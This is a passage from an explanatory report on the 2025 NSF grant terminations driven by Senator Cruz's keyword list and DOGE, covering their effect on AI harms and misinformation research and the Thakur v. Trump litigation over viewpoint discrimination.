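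The Democrats also wrote repeatedly that Cruz had demanded the cancellation of these grants, but his staff did not ask for that in their conclusion. They recommended ending the Biden-era diversity policies at NSF and withholding federal money from universities that discriminate. But they also cited the Coburn amendment of 2013 as a precedent, noted that NSF had responded to it by cancelling a round of political science grants, and wrote that the agency "sorely needs another reckoning". When Cruz released the full list in February 2025, he asked for "significant scrutiny" of the awards on it. By then NSF was screening about 10,000 existing grants for keywords, and the Democrats found that all of those keywords also appeared on Cruz's list.

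### What the list meant for AI research

Awards on the list that mentioned artificial intelligence came to $217 million, about a tenth of the total. The largest grant on the whole list was $29 million for the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its director, William Gropp, said he did not know why the grant was listed, since "we're an AI resource for the nation."

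Some AI grants matched the staff's description. Their main example was a $5 million project by Arizona State University and two other universities on "gendered racial equity in artificial intelligence education". One of its leaders, Angela Stewart, had written on social media in 2020 that people should ask how AI "shifts power", not whether it is good or fair. A taxpayer who thinks NSF should stay out of such debates can fairly object to this grant. But it was mainly an education project, so it is very weak evidence about research on whether AI systems work safely.

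The keywords posed the greatest risk to research on AI harms, because they included "biased", "discrimination", "stereotypes", "hate speech" and "polarization". A computer scientist who measures whether hiring software treats men and women differently can hardly describe the project without using two or three of them, so her grant could be flagged whatever she thought of diversity programmes. Neither "misinformation" nor "safety" was a keyword, so a purely technical AI safety project could usually avoid being flagged unless the proposal included too much about outreach.

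Being listed harmed researchers even before anyone lost money. The Democrats quoted one researcher as saying "just being on the list is scary", and reported that some researchers had received death threats. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it can't show how common the threats were.

### The case against public funding

The critics had better arguments than their keyword list suggests. One is that taxpayers should not have to fund one side of a political dispute. If moderators think conservatives break misinformation rules more often, then whatever the engineers intended, better enforcement will fall mainly on conservatives, who will have helped pay for it. The WiseDex developers described their aim as more consistent enforcement. That is reasonable and ought to help anyone whose posts are treated unfairly, but consistency doesn't help when the rule itself is slanted or mistaken, because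 a better tool then enforces it more thoroughly.

This argument is much stronger against tools for removing or answering speech than against studies of how false claims spread or how often moderators make mistakes. Anyone can use such studies, including critics who want to show that moderation fails. Meedan's partners said they wanted to advance scientific understanding as well as build tools, so a single Track F grant could cover both kinds of work.

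The critics are also right that "misinformation" and "harmful bias" are vague enough for an official to apply them to any opinion they dislike. The usual reply is that researchers have to define their terms before they can measure anything, and in a good project they do. In the computer vision study, "biased" has a precise and politically uncontroversial meaning. Reviewers can therefore ask applicants who will decide what is false or harmful, and by what standard, and turn down those without a good answer. That seems better than refusing to fund anything that contains the words. Cruz's staff had the same problem with "DEI" and "neo-Marxist", which they applied broadly enough to include a supercomputing centre.

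The demand for open competition and peer review is reasonable, but it counts against only some of the spending. NIST had not announced a competition when the Science Committee wrote to it. But NSF had published a call for Track F and made the teams compete again for the second stage, and the grants on Cruz's list had passed merit review. Cruz's staff could reply that merit review is no protection if NSF has told its reviewers to reward the wrong things, but that is an objection to the criteria, some of which Congress wrote.

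Another worry is that safety rules protect large firms. A company with thousands of employees can afford testing and paperwork that would ruin a start-up, so it may welcome rules that keep competitors out. If people close to the industry also produce the research behind the rules, the public has reason to be suspicious. RAND's position in 2023 is the obvious example. But cutting public funding would make this problem worse. Companies would still research their own products, donors would still fund some of the other research, and fewer people without a stake in the results could check them. Public research can also help small firms by showing that a proposed test is useless or needlessly expensive.

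### Three separate objections

The reports are easier to understand if one separates three objections they often combine: to regulating AI, to government involvement in moderating speech, and to government funding of diversity programmes. A person can hold any one of these objections without the other two, and each applies to different research.

Someone who objects only to government involvement in moderation has good grounds to oppose WiseDex, and perhaps to ask NIST what it means by harmful bias in a chatbot. That objection doesn't apply to the computer vision study, or to the University of Virginia project that looks for traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. If the objection is only to diversity programmes, the Villanova grant could drop the Girl Scouts and keep the concussion research. A consistent critic of those programmes would also have to change the broader impacts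 law, which Cruz was in a position to propose as a senator.

Opponents of regulation have the weakest reason to cut research, because a safety test that may lead to a new rule may also show that a system is safe enough to leave unregulated. Lucas could defend NIST's voluntary framework in 2023 and still press the agency about RAND later that year, because he was objecting to how it planned to award the money.

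The December 2024 report conflated two of these objections by treating NIST's work on AI risk as an extension of content moderation. Cruz's keywords similarly conflated diversity with research on discrimination by machines. A word such as "bias" can place a grant in any of these disputes, and the grant's author can't easily remove it from them because she can't rewrite the description, which is already in a public database.

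## Mass termination of research grants, January to June 2025

NSF ended nearly 1,700 research grants between 18 April and 5 June 2025. A year later it admitted in court that it had chosen some of them with a word list from Cruz's report, without assessing each grant separately. AI research was probably a small part of what it cut, but at least one AI project seems to have lost its grant because of a single word.

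### From the January orders to the April letters

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump told agencies to end all "equity-related" grants within 60 days, as far as the law allowed. The next day he ordered an end to diversity programmes. He also set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, and told agencies to review their existing grants with it. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who is hearing a lawsuit by University of California researchers, counted at least eight orders about ending or reviewing grants.

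NSF was slower to act than some other agencies. According to Miller and Zimmer, in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*, it tried to freeze payments on existing grants in January, but a court lifted the freeze and temporarily barred it from ending active grants on the basis of Trump's orders. In February NSF staff searched existing grants for words related to DEI. By the time the 60 days ran out in March, the Environmental Protection Agency had already announced its fourth round of terminations.

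DOGE officials arrived at NSF on 14 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Nature reported that two of them, Luke Farritor and Zachary Terrell, used NSF's grant systems that week to stop awards the agency had approved but not yet finalised.

On 18 April, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a new statement of priorities. Research whose impact was limited to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex no longer fitted the agency's priorities, unless the characteristic was intrinsic to the research question, as in studies of human physiology.

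NSF addressed misinformation in an FAQ. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Misinformation' Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* reported that NSF cited another order from Trump's first day, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". Based on this order, NSF ruled out funding conduct that would unconstitutionally restrict Americans' speech. It also ruled out research on combating misinformation if the research "could be used to" infringe their speech rights. The second rule is much broader, because almost any research on false claims could be used that way by somebody.

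The first termination emails went out the same day. NSF wrote that it had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award and that some were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". The terminations took effect immediately and could not be appealed. Lin found that none of the letters in her case, from NSF or the other two agencies, identified anything the agency objected to in the project.

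NSF said it was not violating the court's temporary order but would not explain why. It may have reasoned that it was now enforcing its own priorities rather than Trump's orders. If so, it undercut that argument the same day by telling staff in a memorandum that the change implemented "administration priorities".

Like NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cut research on false information. Briony Swire-Thompson, a psychologist at Northeastern University, studies why people believe false claims about cancer. On 2 April, NIH told her that this was "research to influence the public's opinion", and she had to stop all work under her grant at once (Science, 2025).

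### Why the totals differ

On 18 April, DOGE published the first count, of 402 "wasteful" DEI grants, and put the savings at $233 million. Nextgov/FCW then obtained a spreadsheet listing about 430 grants worth $328 million. Others also kept count. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2025) analysed data from Grant Watch, a project that tracks cuts to federal science funding. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) used a list by the researchers Scott Delaney and Noam Ross. *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (Lakhani, 2025) gave a figure in September, and *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026) relayed one from a data project called Funding Landscape.

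| Date of count | Grants | Value | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2025 | 402 | $233 million in "savings" | DOGE's announcement |
| Late April 2025 | About 430 | $328 million | Nextgov/FCW |
| End of April 2025 | 1,041 | $613 million | Thimons |
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 1,400 | More than $1 billion | Myers |
| 5 June 2025 | Nearly 1,700 | Not given | NSF's public list |
| September 2025 | More than 1,600 | More than $1 billion | Lakhani |
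| April 2026 | 1,752 | About $1.4 billion | Griffin |

Most of the growth in the count came from new terminations. NSF sent its termination letters in waves, often on Fridays. NPR's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* reported that, after the 1,041 terminations in April, NSF announced 344 more in early May. It then announced another 75. The total, 1,460, matches Myers's figure.

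The dollar figures are harder to compare, because a grant's full value is more than the government saves by ending it. DOGE's figure averages about $580,000 per grant and Nextgov/FCW's about $763,000, most likely because DOGE counted only the unspent money. The unspent share can be small. The publication Indicator surveyed lead researchers on misinformation grants and found that they had already spent most of the money, leaving about $7.5 million that NSF could take back. Only about a fifth of the researchers replied, so Indicator estimated the total loss at around $30 million. That is probably too high, since researchers who had lost a grant had more reason to answer.

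NSF had reinstated 114 awards by 30 June 2025 because of Lin's order, so these awards appear in counts of all terminations but not in counts of grants still terminated. NSF also reversed at least one termination made by mistake. Robert Crease of Stony Brook University, who studies how laboratories get on with their neighbours, lost his grant on 18 April and later got it back, as he recounts in *I'm yet another victim of the Trump administration's incompetence* (Crease, 2025).

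NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026). Outsiders have to find later cases themselves and can easily miss suspensions, which do not appear in public grant records. NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, and Ross's project learned of the suspensions only because people reported them.

Science education lost the most by any of the later counts. Griffin's figures include 839 terminated grants from NSF's education directorate, worth $888 million. The social science directorate lost 320 much smaller grants, worth $91 million in total.

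### Casey Fiesler and Kate Starbird

Casey Fiesler, who teaches information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants in April 2025. NSF ended the one she had considered "totally safe", more than a year early. It was worth about $268,000 and would have paid for social media content to help young people understand how AI works, according to KUNC (2025).

NSF gave Fiesler no reason for terminating her grant. She suspected it was because the word "misinformation" appeared in the grant's public abstract. That is plausible, though the word may have been more than a passing mention, since KUNC also described the project as teaching schoolchildren about AI misinformation. Even if it was, the termination is hard to reconcile with NSF's stated policy, because teaching children how AI can mislead them does not restrict anybody's speech, and NSF had named AI as a priority.

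Kate Starbird's work is much closer to what NSF wanted to stop funding. Starbird, a computer scientist, co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. Her team first studied online rumours, then conspiracy theories and disinformation, according to the University of Washington (2026). She argues that people often go wrong because they interpret evidence through a faulty story, or "frame", even when the evidence is sound. She has also found that politicians and other public figures, influencers and ordinary users sometimes build up a false story together, without a coordinated campaign of fake accounts.

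This work is relevant to AI because AI-generated falsehoods spread through the same networks. It is not an argument for censorship. If the problem is often how a story is framed, correcting or deleting individual posts will achieve less than supporters of content moderation hope, and a critic could cite Starbird to make that point.

It is less clear whether Starbird lost a grant of her own. The best-documented loss at her university is Co-Designing for Trust, a project with the University of Texas at Austin and two Seattle organisations to reduce the effect of misinformation, particularly on Black and rural communities. NSF ended it on 25 April, according to AFT's *Building Trust to Counter Misinformation*. It was an obvious target on both of NSF's grounds, diversity and misinformation. Starbird's comments, relayed by Pakenham-Walsh in *National Science Foundation cancels research grants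 related to misinformation and disinformation*, were about the whole field. She said the cuts came while platforms were retreating from moderation and fact-checkers were losing money, and that together these changes would make trustworthy information harder to find.

Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at Boulder, lost a grant for research on getting around censorship in China. He told Myers of The New York Times that officials might have seen the word "censorship" and assumed the project would censor them. Times reporters also looked through abstracts of terminated grants and found none that called for censoring content. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because abstracts leave a lot out. For example, the WiseDex team's offer to take on the "responsibility of censorship" was in a pitch to NSF.

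### How many of the grants concerned AI

There is no reliable count of terminated grants on AI safety, AI harms or AI policy. Analysts have mostly sorted the terminations by NSF directorate and by whether they had a DEI focus. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* does both, but cautions that its results do not explain why NSF ended the grants.

Neither way of sorting helps much in finding AI grants. A study of biased hiring software could be filed under computing, social science or education. Searching for "artificial intelligence" would pick up projects that only use AI as a tool and would miss a deepfake study that never uses the phrase. Someone would have to read the abstracts. Bateyko and Levy had to read the funding calls they studied, and threw out more than a third of those that contained AI terms.

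The named examples suggest that the terminations affected research on AI harms more than technical safety work. The Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant to design a tool that detects AI-generated photos and videos. Nextgov/FCW's spreadsheet included projects on deepfake detection, disinformation, election security and the protection of cyber-physical systems (machinery controlled by software). Some of the cyber-physical projects may have overlapped with AI safety.

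AI grants were probably a small share of the total. The court found "equity" or "equitable" in 238 of the nearly 1,700 titles on NSF's list, "community" in 111 and "diversity" or "diverse" in 103. Myers put the number of terminated grants on online content only in the "scores", and many of those had little to do with AI.

### How a keyword screen catches the wrong grants

Keyword screening can flag more unrelated abstracts than relevant ones, even when the words are well chosen. Suppose an agency has 10,000 abstracts, and 500 of them are on the subject it wants to stop funding. If the listed words appear in 90% of those 500 and 8% of the rest, the screen will flag 450 abstracts on the subject and 760 on other subjects.

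| | On the subject | Off the subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed word | 450 | 760 | 1,210 |
| Contains none | 50 | 8,740 | 8,790 |
| All abstracts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The search flags 1,210 abstracts, and 63% of them are off the subject. It wrongly flags only 8% of off-subject abstracts, but there are 19 times as many of these as abstracts on the subject, so the mistakes outnumber the correct hits. The search also misses 50 relevant projects whose abstracts use other words.

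These figures are only an illustration. Nobody can calculate the real error rate from NSF's disclosures, which don't show which word led it to which grant. But NSF did make mistakes of this kind if the University of California researchers' lawyers are right about two ecology grants it ended. One was titled "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity", according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). The other also had "diversity" in its title, referring to legumes and the bacteria in their roots.

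Anyone who read those titles would have seen the mistake. At five minutes each, one person could read all 1,210 flagged abstracts in about 100 hours, which is little work when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. NSF also had a warning from the House Science Committee Democrats, whose rebuttal of Cruz's report came out in the week of the first letters and included "biodiversity" among its examples of misread terms.

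Reading the grants would not have resolved every case. A reviewer can quickly rule out a study of leaf diversity, but to decide whether a project that teaches children about AI is "combating misinformation", the agency needs a definition of that phrase as well as a list of words.

### Who chose the grants

The NSF staff who normally decide on grant terminations say they were left out. Their union said that neither programme officers nor grants officers could see what was happening in April 2025. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was driving the terminations. A source at NSF told FedScoop that DOGE did not seem to be carrying them out directly and that instructions went through agency staff. Both accounts can be true if DOGE chose which grants to end and NSF employees processed the paperwork.

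In June 2025 Brian Stone, then running NSF, told Lin's court that the agency had identified grants through "keyword searches and analytics". NSF explained its method further in July 2026, when it and several other agencies signed stipulations (facts that both sides agree not to dispute) in the same case.

NSF stipulated that it had taken its search terms from Cruz's report, Higher Ed Dive reported. It had run them through an internal search tool and selected grants by "general criteria", without assessing each one individually or considering what the researchers would lose. This is very hard to reconcile with the letters, in which NSF claimed to have reviewed every award "carefully and individually". NSF had also told applicants on its website that "there is not a list of words" to avoid, though it may have meant only in new proposals.

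NSF also mentioned terms related to misinformation but did not list them. They can't simply have come from Cruz, whose keywords did not include "misinformation". So there were probably at least two searches, one for diversity with a published list and one for misinformation with a list that is still secret. If a search flagged Fiesler's grant, it was most likely the one for misinformation.

The agencies also conceded that they had picked grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", words the researchers' lawyers quote in a summary on Chambers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these more gently as viewpoints the administration "no longer wished to subsidize".

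This is a remarkable admission, but the government conceded less than it might seem. The agencies agreed to the stipulations in place of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the researchers could have demanded internal documents. The government's lawyers also argue that choosing grants by viewpoint is legal, because every new president brings new priorities and the government may decline to pay for opinions it does not want to promote. The courts have so far disagreed, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026).

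The stipulations apply only to grants held by University of California researchers. NSF very likely chose the other grants in the same way, since Stone had described its method in general terms.

*White House Used Keyword Screening to Kill Billions in California Research Grants* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that NIH said DOGE might have used AI to pick grants for termination. NSF has made no such statement.

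More evidence about DOGE came out in October 2026. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, had obtained NSF messages from April and May 2025 through a freedom of information request. Most were from or about Terrell. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reported that Terrell appeared to have recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress requires NSF to run. He also used a list of grants from the office of Florida's governor.

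In the most important message, sent on 19 May, Terrell wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated," using a common abbreviation for the White House. He added that he thought NSF had not ended these grants yet. The recipient is unknown, and the list is blacked out in the released copy. The message is good evidence that someone at the White House was choosing individual grants, but it does not prove that NSF later ended them.

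Three months before the records came out, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified before the House Science Committee. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him about White House involvement at NSF. He answered, "The White House is not involved in which proposals get funding." After the messages appeared, George Whitesides, another Democrat on the committee, said Kratsios had "tried to mislead Congress, if not outright lie to us."

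The White House denied any contradiction. A spokesperson told FedScoop that Kratsios had "clearly" been speaking for his own office, and that DOGE had only given agencies guidance on existing grants in line with Trump's order on diversity. Neither point is convincing, because Kratsios said "the White House", not "my office", and an order on diversity does not explain a list of misinformation grants. A better defence would be that Kratsios was talking about new proposals and Terrell about old grants. His answer may then have been literally true, but it would still have given the committee the wrong impression.

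### Was AI regulation ever a stated reason?

NSF gave diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as reasons for terminating grants. It said the list was incomplete, but neither the letters nor the stipulations mention AI regulation. The other agencies' search terms covered subjects such as climate change, vaccine hesitancy and gender. Trump's January order on lowering barriers to AI development is not among the eight orders that Lin listed.

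There is little sign that anyone looked for work on testing AI systems, liability or standards, as someone trying to stop research that could support AI regulation would have done. Such a person would also have been unlikely to begin with science education, which lost more money than every other field combined. An unstated motive is still possible, since the White House list and NSF's misinformation terms are both still secret.

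AI researchers lost grants because their work overlapped with two older disputes, one over diversity programmes and the other over who decides what is false online. Whatever NSF's reasons were, legislators on both sides of the debate over regulating deepfakes lose evidence they could have used. A detector that worked well, for example, would have been one of the better arguments that such rules are unnecessary.

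## What the courts protected, June 2025 to November 2026

Researchers at the University of California (UC) lost more than $900 million in federal grants between January and July 2025 and got almost all of them back by suing, CalMatters reported. The part of their case that has survived appeal is about free speech. Judges thought federal agencies had probably punished the researchers for their opinions. Judges gave much less help to researchers whose complaint was that an agency had acted carelessly. The case restored no grants outside UC.

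### Two ways to challenge a termination

A researcher who loses a grant can argue that the agency made its decision badly, or that it punished an opinion.

The argument that an agency made a bad decision relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it gives no real explanation or ignores how people have relied on its earlier decision. NSF's form letters of April 2025 look like a clear example of arbitrary action.

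It is hard to find a court that can hear this argument. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, and Congress has given that consent in separate laws with separate conditions. The APA lets people sue in a district court, an ordinary federal trial court, if they want something other than damages. The Tucker Act covers claims based on a contract with the government, and sends those above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) explains that this court can award money but has no general power to issue injunctions, which are orders to act or stop acting. So if judges treat a grant as a contract, a researcher can't use the APA to have a district court restore it.

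The Court of Federal Claims is a poor substitute. Damages that arrive years later won't keep a research team together, and the university may not win any if the award's terms let the agency stop paying when its priorities change. The court also generally hears contract claims only from the parties to the contract, and the university, not the researcher, holds the grant. If the university prefers not to sue, the researcher may have no court that will hear the claim.

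The argument that an agency punished researchers for their opinions relies on the First Amendment. An agency that stops funding all research on immigration excludes a subject, but one that ends only the studies favouring immigration discriminates by viewpoint, which courts treat as much worse. A researcher's right to be free of such discrimination comes from the Constitution, not the grant agreement, so a district court can hear her claim and order the agency to reinstate the grant. But she has to prove why the agency ended the grant, which is usually harder than proving that the agency gave no good reason.

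### The injunction of June 2025

Six UC researchers filed *Thakur v. Trump* on 4 June 2025. Neeta Thakur, a physician in San Francisco, had been using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) money to study how to protect poor and minority communities from wildfire smoke. Jedda Foreman had NSF grants for science education projects on racial equity and Indigenous communities. None of the six worked on AI, but NSF had sent AI researchers the same kind of termination letter. The university, which held the grants, was not a plaintiff.

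On 23 June, Judge Rita Lin ordered EPA, NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to reinstate grants for two overlapping classes of UC researchers. One class had received form letters with no explanation specific to their grants, and the other had lost grants because of President Trump's two orders against DEI. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. To get it, the researchers had to show that they were likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later payment could not repair.

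Within weeks, NSF stopped paying many grants at UCLA. It argued that these were suspensions and that the injunction covered only terminations. According to Steptoe's *Court Orders Trump Administration to Partially Restore Grant Funding*, NSF's reasons were a shift in priorities and the university's alleged failure to address antisemitism and discrimination. NSF had asked for a plan to correct these problems, but gave no date for resuming payment and no promise that it would resume. On 12 August, Lin found the suspensions indistinguishable from terminations and ordered NSF to reinstate the grants, according to *Federal Judge Orders UCLA Research Grants Reinstated* by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the law firms representing the researchers.

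In September she issued a second injunction, this time covering NIH and the defence and transportation departments. It required the government to restore more than $500 million, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration's grant suspensions* (2025).

### The Supreme Court's order of August 2025

On 21 August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, refused to pause Lin's June injunction. A few hours later, a Supreme Court order in another case, *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, undermined half of the injunction.

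That case concerned roughly $783 million in NIH grants, according to CBS News' *Trump administration asks the Supreme Court to let it move forward*. A district court had cancelled both the terminations and the NIH guidance behind them. Four justices wanted to pause the whole ruling and four wanted to leave all of it in force. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote to pause the ruling on the terminations but leave it in force on the guidance.

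Under Barrett's approach, researchers should challenge an agency's policy in a district court and the loss of their grants in the Court of Federal Claims. They may have to do this one case at a time, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while another court is considering substantially the same facts. She accepted that this could be inefficient, but thought courts had to follow the system Congress had created. A project with a three-year grant could be over before the second case begins, and winning the first case wouldn't restore the grant.

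The plaintiffs in the NIH case later settled. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH agreed to review a batch of their applications under its normal process, without the disputed guidance, and the plaintiffs dropped their remaining claims.

### How the Ninth Circuit divided the researchers

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction in *Thakur v. Trump* for researchers whose only complaint was about the form letters, and on 26 May 2026 it reversed that part of the injunction. The judges thought these researchers were trying to enforce the government's promise to pay, which made their claim contractual. The researchers argued that they had no contract because their universities held the grants. But the Supreme Court had already ruled against some plaintiffs in the same position in the NIH case.

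Judge Morgan Christen agreed, writing that a contractual claim remains contractual whoever brings it and that Congress has not guaranteed every plaintiff a federal court. A researcher may therefore have a strong argument that NSF ended her grant without reading it, but no court that can hear it. Congress could fix this by letting district courts hear such cases.

The judges upheld the injunction for the researchers who had lost grants because of the DEI orders. The government did not dispute on appeal that agencies had ended those grants because they thought the recipients were expressing views on DEI or environmental justice, which the court considered perspectives rather than neutral subjects. The researchers kept their grants because of the evidence that agencies had searched for disfavoured opinions. The agencies' failure to assess each project did not help the researchers in this court.

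The September injunction covers much more money than the June one but is legally weaker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Lin found that NIH had frozen three plaintiffs' grants because of UCLA's alleged conduct, not their research, and she left NIH out of the class with the viewpoint claim. NIH researchers therefore depended on the argument about form letters, which the Ninth Circuit has since rejected. The government's appeal of the September injunction is on hold. In July 2026 the researchers' lawyers tried to add new NIH plaintiffs with a viewpoint claim, and the government objected that it was too late to add them.

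### May the government choose which views to fund?

The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, makes a serious argument. The government generally may not take sides when it regulates speech, but it has to choose which speech to fund because it can't pay for everything. By the petition's figures, NSF funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year, and NEH about 900 of 5,700.

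Two Supreme Court decisions support this argument. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not use the money to counsel or promote abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a law requiring the arts endowment to consider "decency and respect" when choosing artists to support. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that case that it is "the very business of government to favor and disfavor points of view" and that this is why voters elect the people who run it.

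The Department of Justice adds that every administration needs this freedom. President Biden favoured grants that advanced racial equity, so President Trump should be able to favour research that promotes a colour-blind society. Otherwise an outgoing administration could award long grants in its last months and force its successor to pay for ideas that voters had just rejected. The department also asks whether a president could stop agencies from funding projects that advocate racial superiority, and most people would hope so. Researchers remain free to say whatever they like using non-federal money.

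The Ninth Circuit agreed that the government may create a programme, define its purpose or close it. But it found that the government probably may not keep a programme running and remove individual recipients because of their views. The government had described each grant as a "program" that it could choose whether to fund. The judges rejected this because the agencies had picked out grants across many programmes according to the opinions they seemed to express. They also cited the warning in *Finley* that the government may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas", even when it gives subsidies.

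This answer is incomplete. The judges distinguished *Finley* partly because the artists in that case had challenged a rule in general, whereas the UC researchers were challenging particular decisions. The Department of Justice fairly replies that if a criterion is lawful, applying it should usually be lawful too. The court also didn't say how its reasoning would apply to a grant for work that advocated racial superiority.

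But *Finley* involved a much milder policy, which required the arts endowment to consider decency as one factor when it chose among applicants. In 2025, agencies ended grants that had already won a competition, and the Ninth Circuit found that perceived viewpoint was the only reason. The ruling also leaves a new administration free to write different calls for proposals, close programmes or ask Congress for different laws, though it has to let some old grants run out. For UC's NSF and NEH grants, that meant about $59 million, with the last expiring in November 2029. That seems a tolerable price for letting researchers finish their work regardless of who wins an election.

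### What the refusal of 16 November 2026 settled

The government filed its petition on 18 August 2026, and the justices denied it on 16 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Trump v. Thakur* (2026). They gave no explanation, and Higher Ed Dive noted that none of them dissented.

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case kept the June injunction in place for the researchers with the viewpoint claim. It also left in place the Ninth Circuit's opinion, which district courts in the circuit's nine states have to follow. But the refusal is not a ruling that the Ninth Circuit was right. The Supreme Court turns down most petitions, often for reasons unrelated to the merits, and it could take up the same question later, especially if another appeals court disagrees.

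*Thakur* isn't over either. The appeals court decided only that the researchers were likely to win. Both sides have asked Lin for a final judgment, and the government argues that the researchers have no right to sue over grants that legally belong to their universities. The government might still get further with its Tucker Act argument. The Department of Justice said in its petition that it had not pressed that argument against the First Amendment claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the Act limits viewpoint claims too.

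Claudia Polsky, one of the researchers' lawyers, told CalMatters that courts outside the Ninth Circuit were "not technically bound by anything" but would probably find the outcome persuasive. At least one has ruled similarly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) considered claims of viewpoint discrimination, arbitrary action and action without legal authority in a case about the mass termination of humanities grants. It issued a permanent injunction for a nationwide class on 7 May, and appeals are pending.

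How much the courts protect an AI researcher depends largely on where she works. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, who lost her NSF grant on AI education, is outside both the UC class and the Ninth Circuit. Researchers at the University of Washington are in the circuit but not the class, so they would have to bring their own case, though they would have a helpful precedent.

### Why the published sums differ

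News reports have put very different amounts on this dispute, mostly because they count different grants.

| Sum | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 million | Money still unspent on UC's NSF and NEH grants when the agencies ended them | Department of Justice |
| About $150 million | The full value of those NSF and NEH grants | Department of Justice |
| Over $500 million | UC funding covered by the injunction of September 2025 | JURIST |
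| About $783 million | NIH grants in the separate *American Public Health Association* case | CBS News |
| Over $900 million | All UC grants ended from January to July 2025, nearly $600 million of them at UCLA | CalMatters |
| Over $4 billion | All federal research awards to UC in 2024, most of which nobody terminated | Department of Justice |

The Los Angeles Times used the $150 million figure when it reported the Supreme Court's refusal, while CalMatters used the one above $900 million. Both can be right because the petition concerned only the June injunction, and EPA had by then agreed in principle to settle, which left NSF and NEH. Two other reported totals, $324 million and $2 billion, match none of these counts, so adding them to the others or comparing them would be a mistake.

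### Three hypothetical AI grants

Suppose three researchers at a university in Oregon, which is in the Ninth Circuit, lose NSF grants for work on AI. In each case, the university could take a contract claim to the Court of Federal Claims. The researchers' own options are quite different.

One of the three researchers measures whether hiring software rejects qualified women more often than men. NSF ends her grant after searching for words such as "bias" and "equity". She has the strongest case because her situation is close to that of the UC researchers. NSF could object that measuring error rates expresses no opinion for it to punish, but the Ninth Circuit looked at the views that agencies perceived, and NSF has conceded that it cut UC grants it merely presumed to express disfavoured views. That concession doesn't formally apply to grants in Oregon, so she would need to show that NSF chose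 hers in the same way.

Another researcher studies how AI-generated falsehoods spread before elections. The law is much less clear here, because "misinformation" sounds more like a subject than an opinion, and the government has wide freedom to stop funding a subject. The researcher could answer that NSF objected specifically to work on *combating* misinformation and justified this with a presidential order against censorship. That suggests NSF was rejecting one side of a debate about whether anyone should counter false claims. This argument is plausible, but the Ninth Circuit's opinion is only about DEI, accessibility and environmental justice.

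Even at UC, a misinformation researcher may have lost the injunction's protection. The class that survived the appeal covers grants ended under the two DEI orders, not the censorship order. Unless her project also involved diversity, she would have had only the claim about form letters. The lawyers have since asked Lin to certify a broader class, for grants that expressed or seemed to express any disfavoured viewpoint. That class would help the researcher if Lin agrees that misinformation research expresses a viewpoint.

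The third researcher works on tests for dangerous AI systems. NSF closes his funding programme to all applicants, whatever their views. His First Amendment claim is the weakest, because the Ninth Circuit expressly distinguished closing a programme from discriminating within it. He would need evidence that NSF closed the programme to suppress an idea. The Supreme Court has said that even an initial decision about what to fund must not have that aim, but the courts in *Thakur* did not test this rule on the closure of a whole research programme.

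He might do better with a claim unrelated to speech. If Congress had required NSF to run the programme, he could argue that closing it broke the law. That argument would probably fail if NSF had created the programme under its general power to support science. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that when Congress provides money for grants in general, an agency doesn't have to keep funding any particular grant.

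Somewhat perversely, an administration that wants less AI safety research is on firmer legal ground closing an entire programme than ending a single grant because of the opinion behind it.

### What winning was worth

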